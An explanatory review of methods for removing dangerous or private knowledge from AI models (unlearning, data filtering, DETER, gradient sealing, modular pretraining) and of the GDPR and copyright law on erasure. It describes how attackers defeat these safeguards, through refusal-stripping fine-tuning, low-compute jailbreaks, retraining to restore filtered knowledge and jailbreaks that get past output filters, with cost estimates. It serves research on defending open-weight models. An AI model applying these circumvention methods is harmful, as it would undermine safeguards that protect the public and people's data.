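Applying RMU to all 36 layers made it very hard to stop training at the right moment. In one closely monitored run, the share of Perl problems the model solved dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. When the researchers tried to stop five such runs automatically, three damaged Bash too much before reaching the Perl target. When they added Bash to the retain set, all five new runs failed in the same way.

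Editing a single layer worked much more smoothly, and all five runs reached the target without excessive damage, although the researchers chose the stopping points afterward from saved copies of the model. When they then attacked the five edited models, each regained at least half of its lost Perl performance after training on eight examples.

Gentle edits can also be lost when the model is published. Developers usually train in high precision and publish in a more compact format, which rounds each weight to the nearest value it can store. A change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight can vanish in the rounding. In two early runs, the published format showed 2.3 to 7.2 times less forgetting than the training copy, measured by the probability of correct Perl solutions. A developer who tests only the training copy may therefore publish a model that has forgotten much less than the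 tests indicated. Rounding also erased most of the effect of the gentlest recovery attacks, but it is not a defense, because somewhat stronger attacks kept nearly all of their effect.

Proud and Fram conclude that post-hoc unlearning alone can't yet support an open-weight model's safety case, the evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough to release. They tested harmless subjects in small models, and Perl may be unusually hard to unlearn because it overlaps so much with other programming languages, but dangerous biology also overlaps heavily with ordinary biology. Their result agrees with that of Deeb and Roger, who recovered "forgotten" facts by retraining.

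### Attacks that skip the training

Many defenses for open weights are meant to stop an attacker from fine-tuning the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) question whether an attacker needs fine-tuning, since a pretrained model already has a great deal of harmful knowledge and the attacker may only need to get past its refusals. They tested models with such defenses against two well-known attacks that need little compute and no fine-tuning. On three collections of harmful requests, success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

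Some combinations of model and defense held up much better than others. The tests also mainly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which it can do without knowing anything useful. Still, a developer who reports only resistance to fine-tuning has left out the easiest attacks.

Defending against those attacks does not help much against fine-tuning either, and an attacker can choose whichever method the developer didn't prepare for. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing under one of those attacks. Under that attack, the models still refused at least 88.8% of the time, while the refusal rate with ordinary refusal training fell to zero. Eight steps of fine-tuning then removed the refusals from all three.

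### Editing only the relevant parts

If broad edits damage too much and gentle ones don't last, a developer might try to find the parts of the model that matter for the target knowledge and change only those. Proud and Fram tried four ways of doing this, and none clearly beat ordinary unlearning. One lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged the model's knowledge of neighboring facts. Another seemed to make the removed knowledge harder to recover, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features.

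Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, report more success with a method called LOCUS. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, then copy activations from one into the model's processing of the other. If the swap changes how strongly the model favors the hazardous answer, that part of the model matters. Within those parts, they find the directions in which the paired activations differ most and discard whatever overlaps with ordinary tasks. A weight matrix W then becomes

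W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

where the columns of Q are the remaining directions, I is the identity matrix and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit. The method ends with a round of further training, confined to the same parts of the model.

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on the weapons questions in WMDP from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general ability. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general ability. Guessing scores 25%, so before any attack, LOCUS had removed about five eighths of the model's advantage over guessing.

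Das and Roy then attacked models that all started near 40% accuracy. Accuracy rose under every method, but it rose more slowly with LOCUS once the attacks became stronger. They say LOCUS delays recovery but does not prevent it. They compared LOCUS with three general approaches and not with the newest rivals, so LOCUS is a better way to make the edit, but so far it only modestly improves how long the edit lasts.

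### Models that never learned the material

The main alternative is to keep the material out of the pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first checked documents against a list of keywords and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of the listed terms. A small classifier read the rest and decided which to drop. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

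Several models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on filtered data, showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best defenses applied after training could withstand.

The difference is less impressive when measured in money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a modern AI chip and costs $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

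That figure also sets an upper limit on the protection unlearning can provide. Strict removal only makes a model as hard to teach as one that never had the knowledge, and a filtered model is very nearly such a model. Even after perfect unlearning, restoring this knowledge to a model of this size would therefore cost an attacker only about $50, unless the method left the model harder to teach than one that never had it.

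An attacker may not have to train the model on dangerous information, because the prompt can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This result supports the argument by Shumailov and colleagues that removed knowledge can return through a request. Circuit breaking, a defense that retrains the model to scramble its activations on harmful text, helped against information supplied this way. But no defense in O'Brien's study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents. Filtering is therefore least useful for material that a search engine can find, and more useful for knowledge the model would have had to piece together from scattered sources.

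How much filtering initially reduces harmful capabilities also varies. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model kept its useful abilities, but its accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to guessing, fell by only 33%.

### Viral proteins

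Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how the effort needed to undo a filter changes as models grow. They used protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences in proteins rather than from text. These models can help design medicines, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' weights.

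The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worked better as the models got bigger. On one task, predicting the effect of a mutation, increasing model size helped the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the filtered-out proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. At the researchers' prices, this cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, about $14 for 650 million and between $47 and $79 for 3 billion. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, undoing the same filter in a model with a trillion parameters would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000, which a criminal group could afford but a curious individual probably wouldn't spend. Nobody has tested this extrapolation, and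 a language model might behave differently.

These prices leave out the cost of finding the data, which for proteins is close to zero because public databases hold most of the sequences. The measurements also concern predictions about viral proteins, so they don't show how much easier it becomes to cause harm. When the researchers filtered out only some viral families, the model stayed poor at predicting those and did not learn to do so from the others. Controlling access to a small amount of especially dangerous data might therefore protect many models at once.

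Scale, an AI data and evaluation company, reports less encouraging results from its work with several universities on open biology models such as Evo 2. Dangerous knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers even when the obvious documents are left out of its training data, and common techniques can recover it.

### Knowledge in a removable module

Data filtering leaves a developer with a model that nobody can use for legitimate virology. Training a second model on the unfiltered data would solve this but costs far too much for most developers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, produce both models from a single training run. They use gradient routing to collect knowledge of a subject such as virology in an extra module, which the developer can then delete.

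In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the module for a subject such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics gave results close to training on filtered data. A developer could publish the model without the virology module and keep the complete version for approved laboratories.

Modular training avoids a problem that Proud and Fram met when they tried to find knowledge after training, when it was already spread across shared weights. They list it among the approaches they want to test next. But if removing a module leaves a model that closely matches a filtered one, someone with the right documents could probably restore the knowledge about as easily as in the filtered model. Modules make removal more convenient and precise, but not obviously more durable.

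### Making a model harder to teach

Two newer methods are meant to exceed the limit on unlearning by making a model learn forbidden material more slowly than a model that was never trained on it would.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with suppression during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in, and first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, that step is

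θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_F(θ)

where L_F is the loss on those documents, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of suppression. The plus sign makes this gradient ascent, the same method that tends to wreck a finished model. During pretraining it did much less damage, perhaps because the ordinary steps in between kept rebuilding everything else.

Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance by counting how many tokens of biomedical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results for their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, were as follows.

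| Safeguard | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| The same filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

The advantage grew with model size and was only threefold in the smallest model. Other abilities declined only slightly. Loss on general text hardly changed, although the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

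Every model eventually recovered the knowledge. For DETER, recovery took 0.010% as many tokens as pretraining. The attack on DETER costs about four cents, compared with a fifth of a cent for the attack on filtering, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume. This twentyfold increase is substantial if it holds for models a thousand times larger, but so far both attacks cost almost nothing.

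Gradient sealing, the method proposed in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, works on a finished model. Language models contain many small gates, each of which lets a signal through more or less strongly depending on its input. During training, the adjustment to a gate's weights is proportional to

φ′(u) · h

where h is the signal entering that layer, u is the gate's input and φ′(u) is the slope of the gate's response. When u is very negative, the slope is close to zero, and training hardly changes those weights. The developer briefly trains a throwaway copy on forbidden material to find out which gates become more active. Then the developer returns to the original model and trains it to keep the inputs of those gates very negative whenever forbidden material appears.

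The researchers attacked the sealed version of Zephyr-7B, the model that McKinney and colleagues also used. After 125 training steps, its accuracy on biology questions in WMDP was 34.13%, compared with 65.36% for the undefended model. A copy treated with plain RMU resisted the same attack almost as well, scoring 34.83%. McKinney and colleagues had restored nearly all of an RMU model's accuracy in 200 steps, so this attack was evidently mild, and the experiment doesn't show how well sealing would resist a stronger one.

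Other results suggest that the seal is partial. In one model, the average slope of the chosen gates fell by only about 24% on forbidden material, leaving it far from zero. After five rounds of training, the sealed version of Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, scored 92.85% on a measure of how much forbidden text it could reproduce. The undefended version scored 90.92%, so sealing gave no protection. The sealed version scored much lower, at 45.08%, when the developer had prepared with exactly the examples the attacker later used, but a real developer could seldom count on that.

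### What recovery costs

| Safeguard | Model | What the attack took | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on one layer | 8 billion parameters, Perl | 8 examples, for at least half of the lost skill | Negligible |
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion parameters, biology | Up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens | $50 |
| Data filtering | 3 billion parameters, viral proteins | 12 to 20 hours on one AI chip | $47 to $79 |
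| DETER | 1.03 billion parameters, medicine | 2.09 million tokens | 4 cents |
| Gradient sealing | 7 billion parameters, biology | More than 150 steps of a mild attack | Unknown |

The table's results can't be ranked across studies, because each study used different models and defined recovery differently. For example, predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does is an easier target than answering difficult questions about pathogens. Comparisons within one study, such as DETER's comparison with filtering, are more reliable.

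Besides paying for computing, a novice would have to collect good training material and run the fine-tuning properly, and a person who could do both might not need the model's help. But only one person has to succeed, because once someone posts a restored version of the model, everyone else can get it free without having to defeat the developer's safeguard. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

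These figures don't apply to a private address, because an attacker looking for it doesn't have it to train on. Fine-tuning on other people's addresses might still recover it after post-hoc unlearning, but couldn't if the developer had removed every page containing it before training. Filtering the training data is therefore a far stronger safeguard for a secret than for published science, as long as the developer finds every copy.

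### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI filtered the pretraining text and trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but it did not rely on either safeguard when deciding whether to publish the weights. To inform that decision, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could and measured the result, which they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

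OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build the company's open-weight model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods. They reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its abilities, then trained it further in biology and in hacking.

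OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of danger, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). For biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

Training improved the model's biology scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. It still scored lower than o3, a closed model below the High level, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it led by only a point on that one. Its hacking ability barely improved, and no version could break into the simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, the model did not reach the High level. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near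 the level of gpt-oss.

This procedure avoids the main difficulty with unlearning, which is proving that the knowledge is gone. It measures only what the model can do after a serious attempt to misuse it, so the developer doesn't have to trust any safeguard. The result still depends on how good that attempt is. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable. Attack methods will also improve while the published weights stay available, so a model that passes narrowly may not remain safe.

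The experiment also provides evidence about filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the pretraining mix for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After further training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well on biology, so halving that text seems to have achieved little. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the much larger effect in *Deep Ignorance* and suggest that the details of a filter matter a great deal.

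Removal could still help a developer pass a test like this by lowering the score the attacker starts from. But it has to withstand the attacker's whole budget, and a million dollars is 20,000 times the estimated cost of undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, so that filter would offer almost no protection in the worst case. It would protect better against people with less money and skill, who are much more numerous. A developer whose model fails the worst-case test should keep the weights closed, since no method so far could make it pass.

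### When other open models know the same things

Suppose a developer does manage to remove some dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it. An attacker can restore the knowledge or use a different model that still has it, and will presumably do whichever is cheaper:

attacker's cost = min(C_restore, C_other)

Unlearning increases only C_restore. If another open model of similar ability already has the knowledge, C_other is close to zero, and even perfect removal makes no difference. By this reasoning, removal is most valuable in the most capable open model, and in subjects where that model is well ahead of the others.

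In specialized biology, C_other is probably low. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 1.4% of notable biological models other than language models. Filtering viral proteins out of one such model has little effect if a comparable unfiltered model is available.

Wallace and colleagues gave comparison with other open models more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. For the comparison, they trained gpt-oss to be dangerous but tested the other models without such training, so they probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added.

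Every developer can argue that its open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released. Each release then looks harmless by comparison, but a series of them can reach a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, doesn't change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

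Proud and Fram wrote in November 2026 that open models had not yet reached the point where removing knowledge from the weights becomes critical, which gives researchers time to improve removal methods. That time may be short, because by Anthropic's own assessment at least one closed model can already help with known weapons, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that open models might spread such abilities within a few months.

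## What data protection and copyright law ask for

A developer can have a legal duty to delete information from a model even if nobody ever attacks it. A person whose address the model has learned may have a right to have it erased, and a songwriter may have a right to stop others from copying a lyric, however hard it is to extract either from the model. For a developer choosing a safeguard, the main legal question is whether the duty concerns what the system outputs or what its weights contain. A filter can meet a duty about outputs, but it doesn't change the weights. European regulators disagree about which kind of duty applies to personal data, and courts in London and Munich gave different answers about copyright one week apart.

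### Erasure that leaves the data in place

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The organization that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, is responsible for it. Article 17 gives people a right to have the controller erase their data on any of six grounds, including that the controller used it unlawfully or no longer needs it. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of information. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected.

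For search engines, "erasure" has mostly meant suppression rather than deletion of stored data. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Google Spain* that people can have links removed from the results of a search for their name, even if the linked page stays online lawfully. The CJEU confirmed in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019) that this right is now based on Article 17. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) that the delisted data stay on the original website and in the search engine's own index and cache. People can still find them with other search terms. A search engine must erase data fully only in exceptional cases, such as when it has ignored a website's instructions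 not to index a page.

The 2019 case arose after CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to delist pages on every version of its search engine. The court decided that EU law requires delisting only on the versions for EU countries. Google also had to discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions, according to the CJEU's *Press Release No 112/19* (2019). Google could therefore comply with the law even if a determined user still found the page.

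By analogy with delisting, a filter that keeps a woman's address out of a chatbot's answers could count as erasure. It might even do more than delisting, because it could also withhold the address when a question doesn't mention her name. A provider could apply the filter only to European users, whereas a change to the weights affects everyone who uses that model.

The analogy is weaker when we compare the developer's role with the search engine's. A search engine helps people find pages that others have published, and the court weighed the right to privacy against the public's interest in finding them. A language model's developer collected the pages to build its own product, and people can still find them without the model. So the public loses less if the developer has to delete its copy, assuming the model contains one.

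### Whether weights contain personal data

In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) bases this on how models process text. A model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Its weights make "ller" likely after "Mü", which reflects a pattern in German and reveals nothing about anyone called Mia Müller. The CJEU has treated internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the Commissioner distinguishes these from tokens and the learned relations between them because they refer to a particular person or to something that person owns.

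The Hamburg regulator also responded to researchers who extract personal details from models. It argued that information counts as personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. It added that extraction attacks take expertise, that confirming a match requires access to the training text, and that attackers who break through technical protections might violate German criminal law. The Danish regulator had similarly concluded in 2023 that a model contains no personal data, comparing it to a statistical report.

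The argument about tokens is convincing for "Mü" and "ller" but not for a long sequence. A single letter reveals nothing about anyone either, but a sequence of letters can spell out a home address. If a model reliably completes a woman's name followed by "lives at" with her street and number, its weights encode a relation specific to her. Extraction isn't always difficult. Ahmed and colleagues got most of a novel from two commercial services just by asking them to continue it. A stalker who extracts an address can check it by going there, without seeing the training text.

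In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the EDPB rejected a general rule that models are anonymous. It found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that information can relate to a person even when encoded, so regulators must assess each model's anonymity separately.

The EDPB's test has two parts. Let d(i) be the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about individual i directly from the model, and o(i) the likelihood that someone obtains them through queries, deliberately or by accident. The model is anonymous only if

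max(d(i), o(i)) is insignificant for every individual i

taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A low average isn't enough, because the condition has to hold for each person whose data the developer used in training. The EDPB doesn't say what number would count as insignificant.

An output filter lowers only o(i). The EDPB notes that such measures may not affect direct extraction, and it tells regulators to consider direct access to the model even when the developer has protected the deployed system. It also counts the means available to the developer. If employees can type the woman's name into the unfiltered model and read her address, the model seems to fail the test even if no customer can.

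The two views therefore have different consequences for a developer or a company that uses its model.

| Situation | Hamburg | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives out her address | She can demand erasure or correction of the output | She can make the same demand, and may also have a claim about the model |
| A filter blocks the address, but the weights still encode it | The model contains nothing to erase | The model still contains her data, so she may still have a claim |
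| A company stores the model on its own server | Storage alone is outside data protection law | Storage is covered if someone could reasonably extract personal data |
| A company uses a model that another firm trained unlawfully | The other firm's violation doesn't affect the company's use | The company should have checked how the other firm obtained the data |

The EDPB's view carries more weight, since national regulators must take the utmost account of it, while Hamburg presented its paper as a contribution to the debate. But the EDPB is not a court, and the CJEU had not ruled on language models when Hamburg wrote. Bogen and colleagues call the application of Article 17 to trained models "very much up for debate". In September 2025, the CJEU ruled in another case, *EDPS v SRB*, that the same data, stripped of names, can be personal for an organization that can identify the people and not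 personal for one that can't. That may help a company that uses a model only through an API, but it doesn't help a developer that can query the bare model.

Since January 2025, California's privacy law has recognized that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. A provider might argue that a system with a perfect filter isn't capable of outputting it, but that argument would be hard to make if the provider had published the model's weights.

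### When a filter is an acceptable substitute

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives the most detailed practical advice. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) follows the EDPB in treating many language models as containing personal data. It calls retraining without the data the most effective remedy, but accepts output filters where retraining would be disproportionate.

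The regulator decides what is proportionate by comparing the harm that disclosure could do with the cost and difficulty of the remedy. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large model that draws on many public sources. The developer can in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim, and its developer must propose a solution even though the person never objected to being in the training data.

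Developers can reduce the cost per request by handling many requests together. A $50 million retraining that covers 10,000 requests costs $5,000 per request. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the additional cost is mainly for finding the relevant pages and leaving them out. A developer can therefore reasonably say that retraining its current model for one person is disproportionate, but it has a much weaker excuse for using that person's data again in the next model.

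The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond to a request, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests. CNIL allows controllers to use filters until the next round of training, and for longer if retraining remains disproportionate. This is the clearest official support for filtering the data now and removing it from the weights later.

The developer must show that the filter is effective and robust, which CNIL takes to mean that people can't circumvent it. Few filters would meet that standard if it were read literally, since the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025. Filtering out one address is easier than filtering out dangerous biology, but a user might still get the address one letter at a time. Whether a filter is enough therefore depends largely on whether CNIL requires one that nobody can defeat or one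 that resists reasonable attempts.

CNIL also prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have complained. A general rule might detect private addresses in any response and replace them. In the woman's case, the developer could then delete its last copy of her address and still keep the model from revealing it. But the service would also withhold addresses that people have good reasons to ask for, such as that of a plumber who works from home.

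A blacklist can also expose the people on it. If a service refuses to discuss only certain names, its refusals may reveal who asked for erasure, much as the clinical assistant's refusals revealed a patient's HIV treatment. CNIL therefore tells developers who use a blacklist to keep it secure and to test whether it makes such inferences easier.

Filters can help the companies that build on a model more than they help the model's own provider. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) accepts that the use of a filtered system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model inside it contains personal data. To qualify, the system must prevent all users, even malicious ones, from reaching or recovering the model by any reasonably likely means. The system's provider must also test it with extraction attacks and show that the remaining likelihood of success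 is insignificant. The provider of the underlying model keeps its own duties.

A company that relies on a filter to avoid legal duties can still acquire them if someone finds a way to extract personal data, such as a new jailbreak. The company must then prevent further use of the method and consider whether a data breach has occurred. If a breach puts people at risk, the company must notify CNIL within 72 hours. In serious cases, the regulator may require the company to retrain the model or withdraw it.

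In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar order of preference to the GDPR for sensitive data, such as health records, that end up in a model despite precautions. A developer that finds such data would have to remove them. If removing them took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

### The complaints against OpenAI

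noyb's complaints show what happens when the data are wrong. In April 2024, the group complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person too.

A filter is a poor remedy because Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to correction, and withholding a false date doesn't supply the true one. A provider could correct the output without changing the weights by adding the true date to the prompt whenever somebody asks about that person. Whether this satisfies Article 16 depends on whether the duty to correct extends to the model itself.

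The Norwegian complaint, from March 2025, concerns a much worse error. ChatGPT had falsely accused a man of murdering two of his children and trying to murder a third. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. By then, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people, and noyb acknowledged that the chatbot no longer made the accusation. noyb still pursued the complaint because the false information might remain in the model.

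OpenAI also displayed a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a disclaimer doesn't excuse the violation, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. In noyb's announcement, she also challenged suppression as a legal remedy, saying that companies can't just hide false information from users while still processing it internally.

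Even Hamburg's approach would give the man a claim. Its paper considers almost the same situation, in which a chatbot gives false information about a person who types in their own name. That person can demand correction of the output but has no claim concerning the model. The EDPB's position helps noyb more because it recognizes that someone may obtain inaccurate personal data from a model through statistical inference. It is still hard to say what the developer should erase, because no training document contained the accusation, and removing a document and retraining would not fix the cause of the error.

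Regulators have not settled the matter. Ireland's data protection authority had taken over the Norwegian case by June 2025, according to noyb, and the case was still pending about 20 months after it was filed. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision on March 18, 2026, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports. Developers therefore have detailed guidance about filters but very few decisions showing how regulators and courts will apply it.

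### Orders to delete a whole model

If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can do much more than grant one person's request. The EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on use, and deletion of the part of the dataset that was used unlawfully. If partial deletion isn't possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the entire dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator should consider the harm, the amount of personal data, the cost, and whether retraining would be enough.

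The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already ordered companies to delete models in smaller cases. In 2021, it accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition, and the settlement required the company to delete the models it had built with users' photos. In 2022, the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders treated the models as products of the violation, so the FTC didn't have to show that anyone could extract a photo or a child's record from them.

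An order of that kind requires the company to give up what it gained from the data, so neither a filter nor unlearning that only worsens the model's answers would satisfy it. Deleting a general-purpose language model used by millions of people would be a far more drastic step. Bogen and colleagues regard deleting an entire model at one person's request as an extreme reading of Article 17, partly because the model also learned from many other people's data.

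Under the EDPB's approach, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but later makes it anonymous by removing personal data from the weights, and shows that its operation no longer involves such data, the GDPR stops applying to that operation. The earlier violation then shouldn't make continued use unlawful, though the regulator can still punish it. Suppression doesn't have this effect, because the data remain in the weights.

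Current unlearning methods would have trouble meeting this standard, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the pretrained facts that such methods had supposedly removed. The EDPB warns regulators that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. The EDPB does not settle whether retraining a model to recover removed facts is a means "reasonably likely to be used". Such retraining seems more likely for published weights than for a closed model that only a few employees can train.

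### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Copyright law generally gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work, so a copy inside a model could infringe even if no user ever sees it, unless an exception applies. AI companies have denied that such copies exist. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" (quoted by Liu and colleagues), and Google made a similar statement that year.

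In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights encoded the lyrics only as probabilities. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics largely word for word. German law permits copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers copies made for analysis, not the memorization of complete lyrics.

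The court also found that the chatbot's answers infringed copyright, and held OpenAI, rather than the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for them. It granted most of GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. The judgment was open to appeal, so it did not settle German law.

Under this reasoning, blocking the lyrics would stop the infringement in the answers but not the one in the weights. It would also make the second harder to prove, because GEMA's evidence came from ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI had blocked the lyrics, GEMA would have needed access to the model or a way around the block. Fine-tuning is one such way, since it has made commercial models reproduce long passages that their ordinary versions did not.

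Removing a lyric should be less demanding than removing dangerous knowledge. Copyright protects the expression, so the model may retain information about the song's subject, writer and chords, but the developer has to stop the weights from reproducing the words. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model that only refuses to recite them would still contain the copy.

A week earlier, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty originally claimed that Stability had infringed copyright by training on Getty's pictures and by generating images that copied them. Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped the claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts at issue, which gave Getty much of what a court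 order could have achieved.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the model available there. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be such a copy, but she rejected the claim because Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's works and had never done so. The weights were the product of patterns learned during training. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

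The two judgments rest partly on different facts, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model output whole lyrics, while the London court found that the model did not store the photographs. An English court with evidence of a memorized song might well decide that the weights contain a copy. But the courts also seem to disagree in principle about whether learned probabilities can count as a copy. Liu and colleagues cite Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that a model that has memorized a work is legally a copy of it, whatever the model outputs. On that view, memorization has to be shown separately for each work, and a model could contain a copy of one novel but not another.

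### Output filters and fair use

In the United States, a copy can be lawful if making it was fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. A filter is relevant even if the weights contain a copy, because it affects whether users can get a substitute for the original.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was fair use. He ruled this way even while assuming, as the authors contended, that the models' weights contained compressed copies of their works. The authors didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing text, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. Alsup noted that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

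Anthropic had obtained many of the books as pirated copies, and Alsup found that keeping a library of them was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not the models. It covered past conduct, and the plaintiffs kept any claims about infringing outputs.

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favor. Meta had trained its Llama models to avoid reproducing text from their training data. Even with prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books, an expert could not get more than 50 words from any of them. Chhabria found that the plaintiffs hadn't presented enough evidence of market harm, but warned that AI-generated books might still harm the market for human ones without copying any passages. A filter would not help a developer against that harm.

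In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed with music publishers to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to future models. The publishers can report failures, which Anthropic must investigate. A federal court approved the agreement in January 2025, while the dispute about training continued. The agreement lets the publishers enforce suppression, but it doesn't establish that suppression is all the law requires.

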